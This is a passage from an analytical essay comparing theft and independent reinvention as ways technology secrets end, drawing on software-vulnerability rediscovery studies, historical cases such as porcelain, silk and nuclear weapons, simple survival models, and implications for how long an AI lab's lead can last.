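Jason Healey of Columbia University made the more basic objection that Ablon and Bogart could count only the rediscoveries that became public, according to The Intercept (2017). A foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw would keep quiet, so the flaw would still look secret. The public rate is therefore a minimum for a holder worried about rivals. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also warns that the collection is small and may be unusual.

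### Why a second study found a higher rate

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied flaws reported to the makers of four widely used programs. They looked mainly at the most serious flaws and counted a rediscovery when two parties had independently reported the same one.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Google's browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
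| Android, Google's phone system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, Mozilla's browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Schneier (2017), *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year. The researchers then checked the records by hand and removed cases in which Google's testing software had reported the same flaw twice or one person had sent in several reports.

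Even the lower figures are far above RAND's, especially over short periods. A second party had reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws within a month, about eight times the share of RAND's collection that outsiders found in three months.

The two studies followed different kinds of searchers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who find flaws for private use look for different kinds of flaws, and use different methods, than people who report them publicly. Many public searchers use fuzzing, in which a program feeds software random data until it crashes. Others study the code by hand and find flaws that fuzzing misses. Two people who run similar fuzzers on the same browser are much more likely to find the same flaw than two people who look in different places.

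Companies also pay for reports of software flaws, which leads many people to search the same popular programs. Chrome's public record of reported bugs may have pointed people toward similar flaws, so some second discoveries may not have been entirely independent.

Both studies miss some rediscoveries. In Herr and colleagues' data, the count effectively stops when the maker publishes a fix, because nobody has much reason to report the flaw after that. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that had gone unnoticed for years, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

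RAND's collection is more like a guarded secret, because its holders kept the flaws to themselves and had invested in exploiting them. The higher rediscovery rate is a better guide when many capable people search the same area for a reward, as when AI companies look for better training methods.

Bugcrowd, a company that organises searches for software flaws, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing that its searchers refound 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those in the next tier. Severe flaws pay better, which should attract more searchers and lead to more rediscovery, but they may also be harder to find. An important secret can therefore last if the difficulty of finding it grows faster than the number of searchers.

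Neither study measured theft, so they can't show whether theft or reinvention usually comes first. Herr and colleagues mention one small sample that includes both. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, including five serious flaws. Somebody else had already found one of the five, so reinvention had ended that secret and the leak ended the other four. But because the sample comes from a leak, it is certain to make leaking look important.

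### Whether AI has raised the rate

In 2026 people who maintain Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, reported a sudden rise in rediscovery. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted in Willison (2026), said that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. The list was also receiving duplicate reports every day, in which different people had found the same bug. Tarreau said this had "never happened before".

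Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May about "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Tom's Hardware reports that the project had just added a formal rule on AI-found bugs to its documentation. According to the kernel documentation, people should treat any such bug as public because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day.

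These discoveries are still independent even when both people used the same tool, since neither received the other's private information. Herr and colleagues applied the same rule to fuzzers. But the maintainers were describing their experience and did not calculate a yearly rate comparable to RAND's. Their duplicates also mainly show that AI users find the same flaws as one another, not that they find the flaws spies discovered by hand years ago.

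Older secrets may also be at risk. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for at least a decade in widely used code became several times more frequent. A quarter of the flaws in RAND's collection had lasted more than nine and a half years, and such flaws may now be less safe. Lbath and colleagues still cite RAND's figure of about 5.7 percent a year, which comes from data that ended in 2016. They also found no noticeable change so far in how soon attacks follow disclosure.

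Experiments give a better idea of which flaws AI can find again. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), AISLE, a company that uses AI to find flaws, tested whether cheap models could rediscover 95 flaws its own system had found. It gave ten models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine. A more powerful model judged whether each answer identified the same mistake, cause and consequence. With four attempts each, the best model found 65 of the 95, or 68 percent, and the ten models together found as many as 84.

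Naming the files for the models removed much of the search, so a rival's chance of finding such a flaw unaided is probably lower than 68 percent. The models also missed different flaws. One attempt each by four different models found slightly more flaws on average than four attempts by the best model. So a secret is less safe from several rivals with different tools than from as many rivals who all use one tool.

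All the models missed the same 11 flaws when given extra background on the code. Nine of these were in programs written in C, a language common in basic internet software. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a harder test with six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Even when given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, and a longer search might have found more.

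For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran the same AI searches for software flaws five times. Of the flaws the models found that Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, 85 percent appeared in all five runs. Nearly half of the models' other reports, some of which may have been false alarms, appeared only once. People who run the same model will therefore keep finding the same flaws as one another when conventional tools can already detect them, but only one person may find a subtler flaw.

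## What the cases share, and how the choice of cases shapes the answer

Counts of papers, patents and software flaws show how often people find the same thing independently, but they contain almost nothing about theft. Comparing reinvention with theft therefore requires the histories of individual secrets.

| Secret | What it consisted of | Exclusive period | How it ended | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
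| Chinese porcelain, as against Europe | A recipe of two minerals and the skill to fire them | About 133 years from the first Medici trials | Reinvention in Saxony | High |
| Meissen porcelain | The Saxon recipe, kilns and firing skill | Less than 11 years | A kiln master left for Vienna | High |
| Public-key cryptography | A mathematical idea | About 5 years | Reinvention at Stanford and MIT | High |
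| Differential cryptanalysis | A method of attacking ciphers | At most 14 to 16 years | Reinvention by academics | Fairly high |
| Atomic bomb | A weapon design | Very short, since the theft came before the first test | Theft by Klaus Fuchs | High |
| Hydrogen bomb | A design idea | At most 2 years 10 months | Soviet reinvention, possibly with one stolen ingredient | Moderate |
| Soviet gas centrifuge | A machine design and practical skill | Start unclear; ended between 1956 and 1960 | Gernot Zippe left and built it again | High |
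| Urenco gas centrifuge | Improved designs and knowledge of suppliers | Start unclear; ended from 1974 | Theft by Abdul Qadeer Khan | High |
| OpenAI's o1 | A method of training reasoning models | About 4 months between announcements | Reinvention after a strong hint | Moderate |

Five of these nine secrets ended through reinvention and four through theft, which here includes staff leaving with what they know. New evidence about the hydrogen bomb or DeepSeek's R1 could reverse that majority of one. Even if the nine were a random sample of all technology secrets, reinvention's true share could be anywhere from about 21 to 86 percent, using the usual 95 percent margin of error.

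The count also depends on definitions. Stölzel and Zippe were not spies, so counting only spying as theft would give five reinventions and two thefts. The claim concerns secrets that lasted for years or decades, but only three of the nine clearly lasted ten years, which is far too few to support a rule. Two of those three ended through reinvention and the third, Meissen's, through a worker's departure.

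The nine cases are not a random sample, either. Porcelain and public-key cryptography are well-known examples partly because their reinventions make good stories. Someone arguing that theft ends most secrets would start with silk, tea and Venetian mirrors.

### Silk, tea and mirrors

*The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration* (Zanier, 2020) dates the domestication of the silk moth in China to about 4000 BCE or earlier. Silk farming spread first to Korea and Japan and then, by about the third century CE, west to Khotan, an oasis kingdom in what is now western China. The seventh-century Chinese pilgrim Xuanzang recorded a story that a princess had smuggled silkworm eggs into Khotan when she married its king.

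The more famous theft took place in the sixth century, when the Byzantine Empire was buying its silk from its Persian enemies. The historian Procopius, in *The Roman Silk Industry, c. 550*, writes that some monks offered to end the emperor Justinian's reliance on this trade. They told him that live silkworms would not survive the journey but that eggs would be easy to hatch. Justinian promised them a reward, and they went back to fetch the eggs. Another Byzantine writer, Theophanes, credits a Persian who carried the eggs in a hollow stem.

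The American Historical Association (2024) regards both the Khotan and the Byzantine thefts as legends. Feltham (2009), in *Justinian and the International Silk Trade*, complains that writers have turned Procopius's single paragraph into fantasies about industrial espionage. The hollow stem shows how this can happen. In a Victorian translation, the eggs are "(concealed)" in a walking stick, but the translator added the word in parentheses. Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, translates the passage without mentioning concealment and suggests that the stem may have helped keep the eggs alive.

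Wu also finds no solid evidence that anyone in the Byzantine Empire raised silkworms between Justinian's time and the eleventh century, and the empire relied heavily on imported raw silk until at least the tenth. Zanier believes the story of the eggs but thinks the attempt either failed or continued with poor results. One reason is that silkworms eat mulberry leaves, and in a dry climate farmers must wait six to eight years before they can safely strip a young mulberry tree. The tree takes about twenty more years to reach full size.

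The eggs probably came from Khotan or nearby, and the Byzantine Empire seems to have gained silkworms without China's best method of producing thread. Chinese workers killed the insects inside their cocoons, usually in boiling water, so they could unwind each cocoon as one continuous thread. Farmers in Khotan let the moths break out, which cut the thread into short lengths that people then had to spin like wool. Wu thinks they did this because of Buddhist objections to killing or because they did not know the Chinese method. Byzantine writers were still describing Khotan's technique in the twelfth century and later.

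It is fairly certain that Byzantium obtained domesticated silkworms from abroad, but much less certain that anyone stole them. Neither Procopius nor Theophanes mentions a law against taking the eggs, and the monks in Procopius's account said they had learned the craft while living abroad.

The British theft of Chinese tea is much better documented. The East India Company sent Robert Fortune, a Scottish botanist, to China in June 1848 to obtain the best tea plants, along with workers and tools for its plantations in the Himalayas. Fortune recounts in *A Journey to the Tea Countries of China* that he dressed in Chinese clothes, travelled far inland and bought plants. He sent more than 20,000 plants to the Himalayas, with eight expert tea makers. He also reported that green and black tea could come from the same variety of plant, processed differently.

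Rose, in *The Great British Tea Heist*, calls Fortune's expedition a "bold act of corporate espionage". Fortune went further from the treaty ports than foreigners were allowed to go, but he paid for plants and hired the tea makers under contract. Whether he acted illegally also depends on the agreements between Britain and China. Lu (2026) examines these agreements for British plant collectors generally in *Rethinking the Legitimacy of British Botanizing in Late Qing China (1840–1912)*.

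George James Gordon had taken tea from China before Fortune, however. A company committee sent him there in 1834, and his seeds reached Calcutta in January 1835. A British company began producing tea commercially in Assam, in north-east India, in 1840, eight years before Fortune set out. Most of Fortune's plants later died. The processing skills and tools he brought seem to have done more for Indian tea than the plants did, so this famous case of theft was mainly one of recruiting skilled workers.

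The glassmakers of Murano, an island near Venice, made mirrors that French aristocrats imported at great expense. Although Venice had been willing to have emigrant artisans killed, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, a minister of Louis XIV, hired some of the Murano glassmakers to work in France. In October 1665 the king chartered a royal mirror factory, which survives as the company Saint-Gobain. Other glassmakers had emigrated earlier, so it is hard to say how long Murano had the method to itself.

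If all three count as thefts, theft leads reinvention by seven cases to five, instead of trailing by five to four. A writer could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing a few different famous examples. The verdicts on silk and tea are also weaker than the popular versions of those stories suggest.

### Why an organism must be taken

Two groups can discover the same idea because the facts behind it are the same everywhere. Groups in Cheltenham and Massachusetts both based encryption on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the result is hard. The Saxon potters did not even need the same ingredients as the Chinese, since alabaster could replace petuntse.

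The genes of a domesticated silk moth depend on which insects farmers happened to keep in each generation over thousands of years, and nobody could work them out by studying a piece of cloth. In this respect they are like the number that Louis Ridenour thought of and told nobody. A rival therefore has to obtain a live specimen or settle for another species.

Several peoples made silk from species other than the Chinese moth. Weavers in the Indus basin were using silk from wild silkworms by about 2450 to 1900 BCE, according to the archaeological evidence that Wu reviews. Aristotle described people raising a local silkworm for cloth, a practice that began on the Greek island of Kos. People thus probably thought of making cloth from cocoons more than once. But these insects produced different silk from the Chinese moth, and wealthy Romans kept importing Chinese silk.

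A rival that obtains an organism can breed more of it, whereas someone who stole a little plutonium could not grow more. The monks told Justinian that a silkworm laid innumerable eggs, so one successful trip could supply a whole country if the eggs survived and people knew how to raise the worms.

Tea shows that this argument applies only if the holder controls every source of the organism. Kew (2015) quotes an account of how a man named Bruce found tea growing wild in Assam. The Singpho people already brewed it. The East India Company showed little interest at first, but growers in Assam came to rely on the local variety. Because tea also grew outside Chinese control, they did not need to invent the plant or steal it from China.

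A list of secrets made up mostly of organisms and crafts will therefore contain many thefts, while one drawn from mathematics and physics will contain many reinventions. Any general figure for "technology secrets" would depend on the proportion of each kind in the list.

### How surviving for decades changes the odds

Listing every technology secret that lasted at least twenty years and recording how each one ended would avoid these problems, but the list could still be misleading about what threatens a new secret.

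Let *a* be the theft rate, the chance each year that somebody steals a secret still held, and *b* the reinvention rate, the chance each year that a rival finds it independently. To keep the calculation simple, ignore the possibility that both happen in the same year. The chance that a secret survives *n* years is then $(1-a-b)^n$. The chance that it survives that long and ends through reinvention in the following year is $(1-a-b)^n b$, and the chance that it ends through theft instead is $(1-a-b)^n a$. Reinvention's share of the endings in that year is:

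$$\frac{(1-a-b)^n\,b}{(1-a-b)^n\,a+(1-a-b)^n\,b}=\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If the yearly chances of theft and reinvention stay constant, the share of secrets ended by reinvention does not depend on how long the secrets last. For example, if every secret has a 6 percent chance of theft and a 4 percent chance of reinvention each year, reinvention ends 40 percent of the secrets that last one year and the same share of those that last fifty.

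Real secrets vary in how easy they are to steal. Suppose there are 2,000 secrets, all with a reinvention rate of 4 percent. Half are leaky, with a theft rate of 20 percent, and half are well guarded, with a theft rate of 1 percent.

Reinvention ends 0.04 ÷ 0.24 of the leaky secrets, or about 167 of the 1,000, and 0.04 ÷ 0.05 of the well-guarded ones, or 800 of the 1,000. Altogether it ends 967 of the 2,000 secrets, or about 48 percent.

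After twenty years, though, hardly any leaky secrets remain. Each has a 76 percent chance of surviving any given year, and $0.76^{20}$ is about 0.004, so about 4 of the 1,000 are left. A well-guarded secret has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, and $0.95^{20}$ is about 0.358, so about 358 are left. Reinvention will eventually end about 1 of those 4 leaky secrets and 287 of the 358 well-guarded ones, or about 79 percent of all the secrets that last twenty years.

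In this example, theft ended most of the leaky secrets early, so the survivors were mostly secrets that were hard to steal. No individual secret became harder to steal or easier to reinvent as it aged. A study of only the survivors would correctly find that reinvention ends most long-held secrets. But that finding would badly mislead the owner of a new leaky secret, because theft will end five out of six such secrets. Among all secrets that ended within the first twenty years, reinvention ended only about 41 percent.

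The 4 percent reinvention rate is close to the rates researchers have measured for scientific papers and software flaws. The theft rates are made up, since nobody has measured theft in a comparable way. The example shows how large the effect can be, but the true size could be quite different.

### When the effect runs the other way

Secrets also differ in how hard they are to reinvent. Suppose every secret has a theft rate of 4 percent a year, but half are easy to reinvent, with a reinvention rate of 20 percent a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 1 percent. These are the rates from the earlier example with theft and reinvention swapped. Reinvention ends about 52 percent of the secrets but only 21 percent of those that last at least twenty years, because rivals reinvent most of the easy ones before then.

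When both rates vary from secret to secret, the result depends on which varies more. Suppose theft rates are either 20 or 1 percent a year, reinvention rates are either 8 or 1 percent a year, and all four combinations are equally common. Reinvention then ends 43 percent of all secrets and about 57 percent of those that last at least twenty years. Its share falls back to about 50 percent for secrets that last at least a century, because nearly all of these are both well guarded and hard to reinvent, and in this example theft and reinvention are equally likely to end such secrets.

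| What differs between secrets | Reinvention's share of all endings | Its share among secrets that last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: theft 6%, reinvention 4% | 40% | 40% |
| Theft 20% or 1%; reinvention 4% | 48% | 79% |
| Theft 4%; reinvention 20% or 1% | 52% | 21% |
| Theft 20% or 1%; reinvention 8% or 1% | 43% | 57% |

Secrets probably differ in both how often they leak and how often they are reinvented. The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know, and a handful of people at GCHQ knew about public-key cryptography, while the wartime bomb project employed a huge workforce. The software flaws in RAND's collection appeared to include some that outsiders found quickly and others that almost nobody could find. It isn't known which rate differs more, so the selection effect could raise or lower the share of reinventions among long-held secrets.

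The two rates may also rise together, because a valuable secret attracts both scientists and spies. If both rates double, the secret will probably end sooner, but reinvention's share of endings stays the same because $2b/(2a+2b)$ equals $b/(a+b)$. Long-lived secrets might then mostly be ones that few rivals wanted, and their survival would be weak evidence about the relative danger of theft and reinvention.

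The strong form of the claim could therefore be true of history but of little use as advice. It describes secrets that have already lasted for years, while someone with a new secret needs to know how likely theft and reinvention each are for that secret.

### What the historical record leaves out

Even a complete search of the archives would miss some endings. A spy who is never caught leaves the victim unaware of the theft, and the country that benefits can present the work as its own. Fuchs passed on sketches in 1948, but Vladimir Barkovsky did not display them until 48 years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. If thefts and reinventions were equally common but a third of the thefts passed for original work, the record would show two reinventions for every theft.

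Governments have another reason to hide theft, because original discoveries bring prestige. But spies want credit too, so Barkovsky, a former intelligence chief, had as much reason to emphasise the stolen papers as the physicist Yuli Khariton had to minimise them. Where both spies and scientists have left accounts, as in the Soviet case, historians can at least compare them.

The original holder usually prefers the opposite story, that the secret was stolen. *Planning for Independent Development*, an article on trade secret law, describes disputes that seem to follow the same course every time. A company shares confidential information with a partner or employee, who later releases a similar product. The company alleges theft, and the other side replies that it did the work on its own. Independent work is difficult to prove once someone has seen the secret. OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek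 is similar, except that DeepSeek had access only to OpenAI's public products and published claims.

Accusations of theft are weak evidence of where an idea came from. The dates of two versions and the technical differences between them are better evidence, as with Sakharov's layered bomb and the Saxons' alabaster, but historians rarely have such useful details.

Good stories also survive better than dull ones. The story of the princess of Khotan is one example. Wu thinks eighth-century paintings of it suggest that it had some basis in fact. But people in Khotan had been raising silkworms since about the third century, so the paintings were made hundreds of years too late to confirm how the first eggs got there. Stories like this probably make theft look more common in ancient history than it was, while undetected spying makes it look less common in modern history.

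Some reinventions are missing as well, especially of secrets that are useful mainly to intelligence agencies, which rarely announce what they find.

Failure leaves less evidence than success, which makes both theft and reinvention look easier than they are. Historians know that Florence tried and failed to match Chinese porcelain because collectors kept pieces from the Medici workshop. A mathematician who spends a year on an idea that doesn't work may leave no record. Failed thefts can also go unrecorded. Historians know of the European traders who supposedly took petuntse home without kaolin only because a merchant told the story to d'Entrecolles as a joke. If historians miss failed searches and failed thefts about equally often, they will overestimate the success rates for both, but their estimate of the share of secrets that end through reinvention rather than theft may be about right.

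Secrets that are still secret are also missing from the record. As far as the public knows, they have so far survived both theft and reinvention, so leaving them out makes secrets as a whole look shorter-lived than they are. The omission doesn't by itself favour either explanation of how secrets end.

### Conditions that favoured each ending

The cases cannot settle how often each ending occurs, but they do suggest what made each more likely.

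Knowing that something is possible helps reinventors less reliably than Norbert Wiener supposed when he said that it got a scientist halfway to the answer. Europeans had Chinese porcelain to examine and still needed 133 years to reproduce it. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, but OpenAI had disclosed which technique it used. How much reinventors know about the method seems to matter more than knowing that someone has succeeded.

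Knowing that a secret exists may do more to encourage theft than reinvention. Public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis were the only two secrets in the table whose existence was unknown to outsiders, and both ended through reinvention. A government is unlikely to send a spy after a method it has never heard of, but a mathematician can discover the method without knowing that anyone is keeping it secret. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that hiding a discovery's existence protects it better against theft than against reinvention.

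Reinvention becomes more likely as the number of capable searchers grows. If one team has a 1 percent chance of finding a secret in a given year, twenty such teams working independently have an 18 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Many Europeans wanted porcelain, but few could test minerals at 2000 °C as Tschirnhaus did. Only a handful of countries had the fission bombs, computers and physicists to look for the hydrogen bomb's design, but they found it repeatedly because each put so many people to work on the problem.

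When a technology depends on craft skill, recruiting skilled workers tends to be the better way to obtain it. France hired people who could make mirrors, Vienna hired a man who could fire porcelain, and Fortune brought tea makers as well as plants. Fortune reported that when he asked some Chinese workers to make tea from the leaves of a different tree, they succeeded, so their skill evidently didn't depend on having the right plant. Documents alone were less useful, as the British bomb team found when it relied on a manual.

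A rival also has to hire the right person, as du Paquier learned in Vienna when he recruited the decorator Hunger before the kiln master Stölzel. Dividing the work among many people, as Jingdezhen did, can protect a craft secret as long as the people who understand the whole process stay.

Access to staff may explain more of the thefts than the nature of the secret does. Meissen's workers could easily reach other German-speaking courts, and Khan worked for a company that already had the designs. Fuchs, who helped design the bomb, gave the Soviet Union a compact idea that its scientists could have worked out themselves. The same kind of access would probably have ended the secret of public-key cryptography, which a disloyal GCHQ employee could have explained on one page. That secret ended through reinvention partly because the few people who knew it were loyal, or because no foreign government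 approached them.

Scarce materials slow both thieves and reinventors. The French had to wait decades for kaolin, and the Soviet bomb team had to wait years for plutonium, even though both already had the information they needed. Such shortages can preserve a holder's advantage long after others learn the secret. They can also make a thief's other knowledge, such as what Khan knew about suppliers, more valuable.

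## What the pattern implies for the length of an AI lead

Several American and Chinese companies have the money, staff and motive to look for better ways to train AI models, and they work on similar problems. If each has even a modest chance of finding what another has found, some rival will probably find it soon, however good the discoverer's security. On this argument, secrecy alone cannot keep one company or country ahead long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

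The argument could fail if a very short lead were enough, or if the leader's advantage came mostly from something rivals can't reinvent, such as a large stock of computer chips.

### How long a lead would have to be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that he defined it as an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), summarises his comparison of past technology races, in which the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States on the atomic bomb and less than three years behind on the design idea for the hydrogen bomb.

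Bostrom thought a gap of this size could be decisive if AI improved quickly enough. A rival six months behind has about 84 percent of the leader's ability if abilities double every two years, but less than 2 percent if they double every month.

He also thought that a group closely watching a competitor might still need months to change its approach. When one reader of Grace's guide asked why such a group couldn't simply run the leader's code, another replied that the group might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win. The history of the French hydrogen bomb supports the second reader's view, since Carayol's colleagues had his design for five months before they backed it, and only a British hint persuaded them.

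Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave the opposing view in the same guide. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and because it earns more by selling its technology widely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team might need to beat only the world's militaries. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than those militaries.

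The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years without giving the United States control of the world. One of Grace's readers thought the United States could have gained that control if its government had been willing to bomb Soviet cities. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The United States never tried, so the case shows only that a government might not use an advantage it has.

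Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Impacts essay on small leads derives its range of 0.3 to 3 years from a historical lead of 30 years. He judged that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes ten times faster, the 30-year lead shrinks to three years, and if it becomes a hundred times faster, to 0.3 years. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a world with progress that fast.

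Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, because people and institutions would stay largely the same. He imagined a project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months, and compared that to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of ten to a hundred times would make six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought necessary.

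He later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that a follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower can gain those 300 ideas in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

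Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, because a leader that gets most of its ideas from public research will see its lead in time shrink as that research speeds up. He still thought a company might gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research itself. One reader suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas, so the shrinking lead in time would matter less. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible.

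*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and China would probably keep its power if its AI always remained nearly as good.

### How much time security can buy

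Suppose ten rivals are looking for a company's training method. Each has a reinvention rate of 0.2 a year, so a rival working alone would take five years on average to find it. If the ten search independently, their combined rate is 2 a year. This is the average number of times a year they would find the method if they kept rediscovering it, so unlike a probability, it can be greater than 1.

Let the theft rate *a* be 1 a year and the combined reinvention rate *b* be 2. If both rates stay constant, the average time until some rival has the method is:

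$$\frac{1}{a+b}=\frac{1}{1+2}=\frac{1}{3}\text{ year, or 4 months}$$

Perfect security would reduce *a* to zero and extend the average lead by two months, to half a year.

Preventing theft prolongs a secret far more when few rivals are close to finding the method. If their combined reinvention rate is only 0.1 per year, the secret lasts about 11 months on average with the same risk of theft, and ten years without it.

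| Combined reinvention rate | Average exclusive period if the theft rate is 1 | Average without theft | Theft's share of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | 4 months | 6 months | 33% |
| 0.5 a year | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| 0.1 a year | 11 months | 10 years | 91% |

These rates are illustrations, and the real rates for AI are unknown. The rediscovery rates for scientific papers and for RAND's software flaws, roughly 2 to 6 percent a year, would put a secret near the bottom row, while the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's paper on R1 would put it near the top row.

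An average also may not show how unlikely a long lead is. Suppose a company needs to be the only one with its method for a year. Stopping theft raises its chance of that from 5 to 14 percent in the first row, and from 33 to 90 percent in the last.

A company's lead depends on many secrets, and strict security can slow the research that produces new ones. Suppose a company makes 12 discoveries a year. If each stays exclusive for four months, the company has an average of four exclusive discoveries at any time. If security extends this to six months without slowing research, the average rises to six. But if security also cuts output by a third, to eight discoveries a year, the average is four again.

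In this simple model, the largest slowdown worth accepting equals theft's share of endings, $a/(a+b)$, which is 33 percent in the first row and 91 percent in the last. The historical dispute over whether theft or reinvention ends more secrets therefore affects how much a laboratory should slow its work for security. The share would have to be estimated from AI secrets of every age, though, because an estimate from secrets that lasted decades may be badly wrong for new ones.

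In the model, a secret is lost once any rival has it. If that rival is small and keeps quiet, the leader may still be far ahead of its main competitors. At a reinvention rate of 0.2 per year, a particular rival that lacks the method would still need five years on average to find it independently.

### Rivals that look in the same places

Ten AI companies count as fewer than ten independent searchers. Their researchers read the same papers, change employers and hear about each other's work, so they tend to try similar ideas at about the same time and neglect the same ones.

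Suppose half of the leader's discoveries are in popular areas, where each of the ten rivals has a reinvention rate of 0.38, and half are in neglected areas, where each rival's rate is 0.02. The average rate is still 0.2 per rival. Without theft, the popular ideas stay exclusive for about three months on average and the neglected ones for five years. The overall average is 2.6 years, compared with six months when every idea was equally easy to find.

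With a theft rate of 1, popular ideas last about two and a half months and neglected ones ten months. Almost all the benefit of stopping theft therefore comes from the neglected ideas. A company that could tell which of its ideas were unusual could protect those and spend much less on the rest.

A company with a lead in AI usually can't tell whether rivals are close to discovering its secret. GCHQ could not have known in 1973 that people at Stanford and MIT would soon solve the same problem. A company might guess from what rivals publish and whom they hire, but a rival's silence could mean either that it hasn't thought of the idea or that it is keeping the idea secret too.

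Staff who change jobs can take methods with them, so the contact that makes rivals search in similar places also raises the theft rate. On balance, this contact could lengthen or shorten a lead.

### When a rival has the method but lacks the chips

The examples so far assume that a company leads because it knows something its rivals do not. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much private technique matters compared with the amount of computing used to train a model. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

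$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and *c* is the computing used to train it. $\delta_t$ is the progress shared by the whole field in period *t*, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of developer *j*, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain about the individual model. The left side converts the score to log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent.

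The estimate for $\beta_c$ was 0.79, so ten times as much computing raises the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing a developer's advantage by 0.79 therefore gives its equivalent in computing, as a power of ten. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was 0.28, so it used its computing about $10^{0.28/0.79} \approx 2.3$ times as efficiently as they did. The figure for Microsoft was about 60.

Developers therefore differed a lot, which explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in scores. But among the best models, more computing explained 80 to 90 percent. The score rose from 30 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first year of the data, to 85 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. This was a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra computing added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3. These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used its computing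 less efficiently, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's.

A developer's advantage also includes more than secrets. Mertens and colleagues count good data, skilled engineering and learning from a stronger "teacher" model as part of it. A spy could copy a recipe much more easily than reproduce a skilled engineering team. If a secret leaks quickly, though, the equation counts most of its benefit as shared progress and so understates the discoverer's contribution.

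The study also provides little evidence about the companies whose secrets people worry about most. Mertens and colleagues estimate that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. These companies don't publish how much computing they use, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Excluding the models that depended on these estimates did not change the main pattern.

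The data also end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1. When Mertens and colleagues included them, computing explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still the largest share. Reasoning models have since become common, which could have changed the balance further.

If the pattern still holds, a rival could know everything the leader knows and still be behind because it has less computing power. If it copied GPT-4.5's methods exactly but had a tenth of the computing power, its model would score about 71 percent instead of 85, by the study's estimate. Shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods, roughly 20 months apart. At that pace, the rival would need almost two years of improvements in methods to make up the difference in computing power.

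By then the leader would have moved on, but the rival would have the ability it originally wanted. Among the main developers, the computing needed to reach a modest score of 15 percent fell 50-fold during the study. A shortage of chips can therefore keep a rival behind the leader for a long time without permanently denying it any particular ability. The wait for plutonium delayed the Soviet bomb in the same way.

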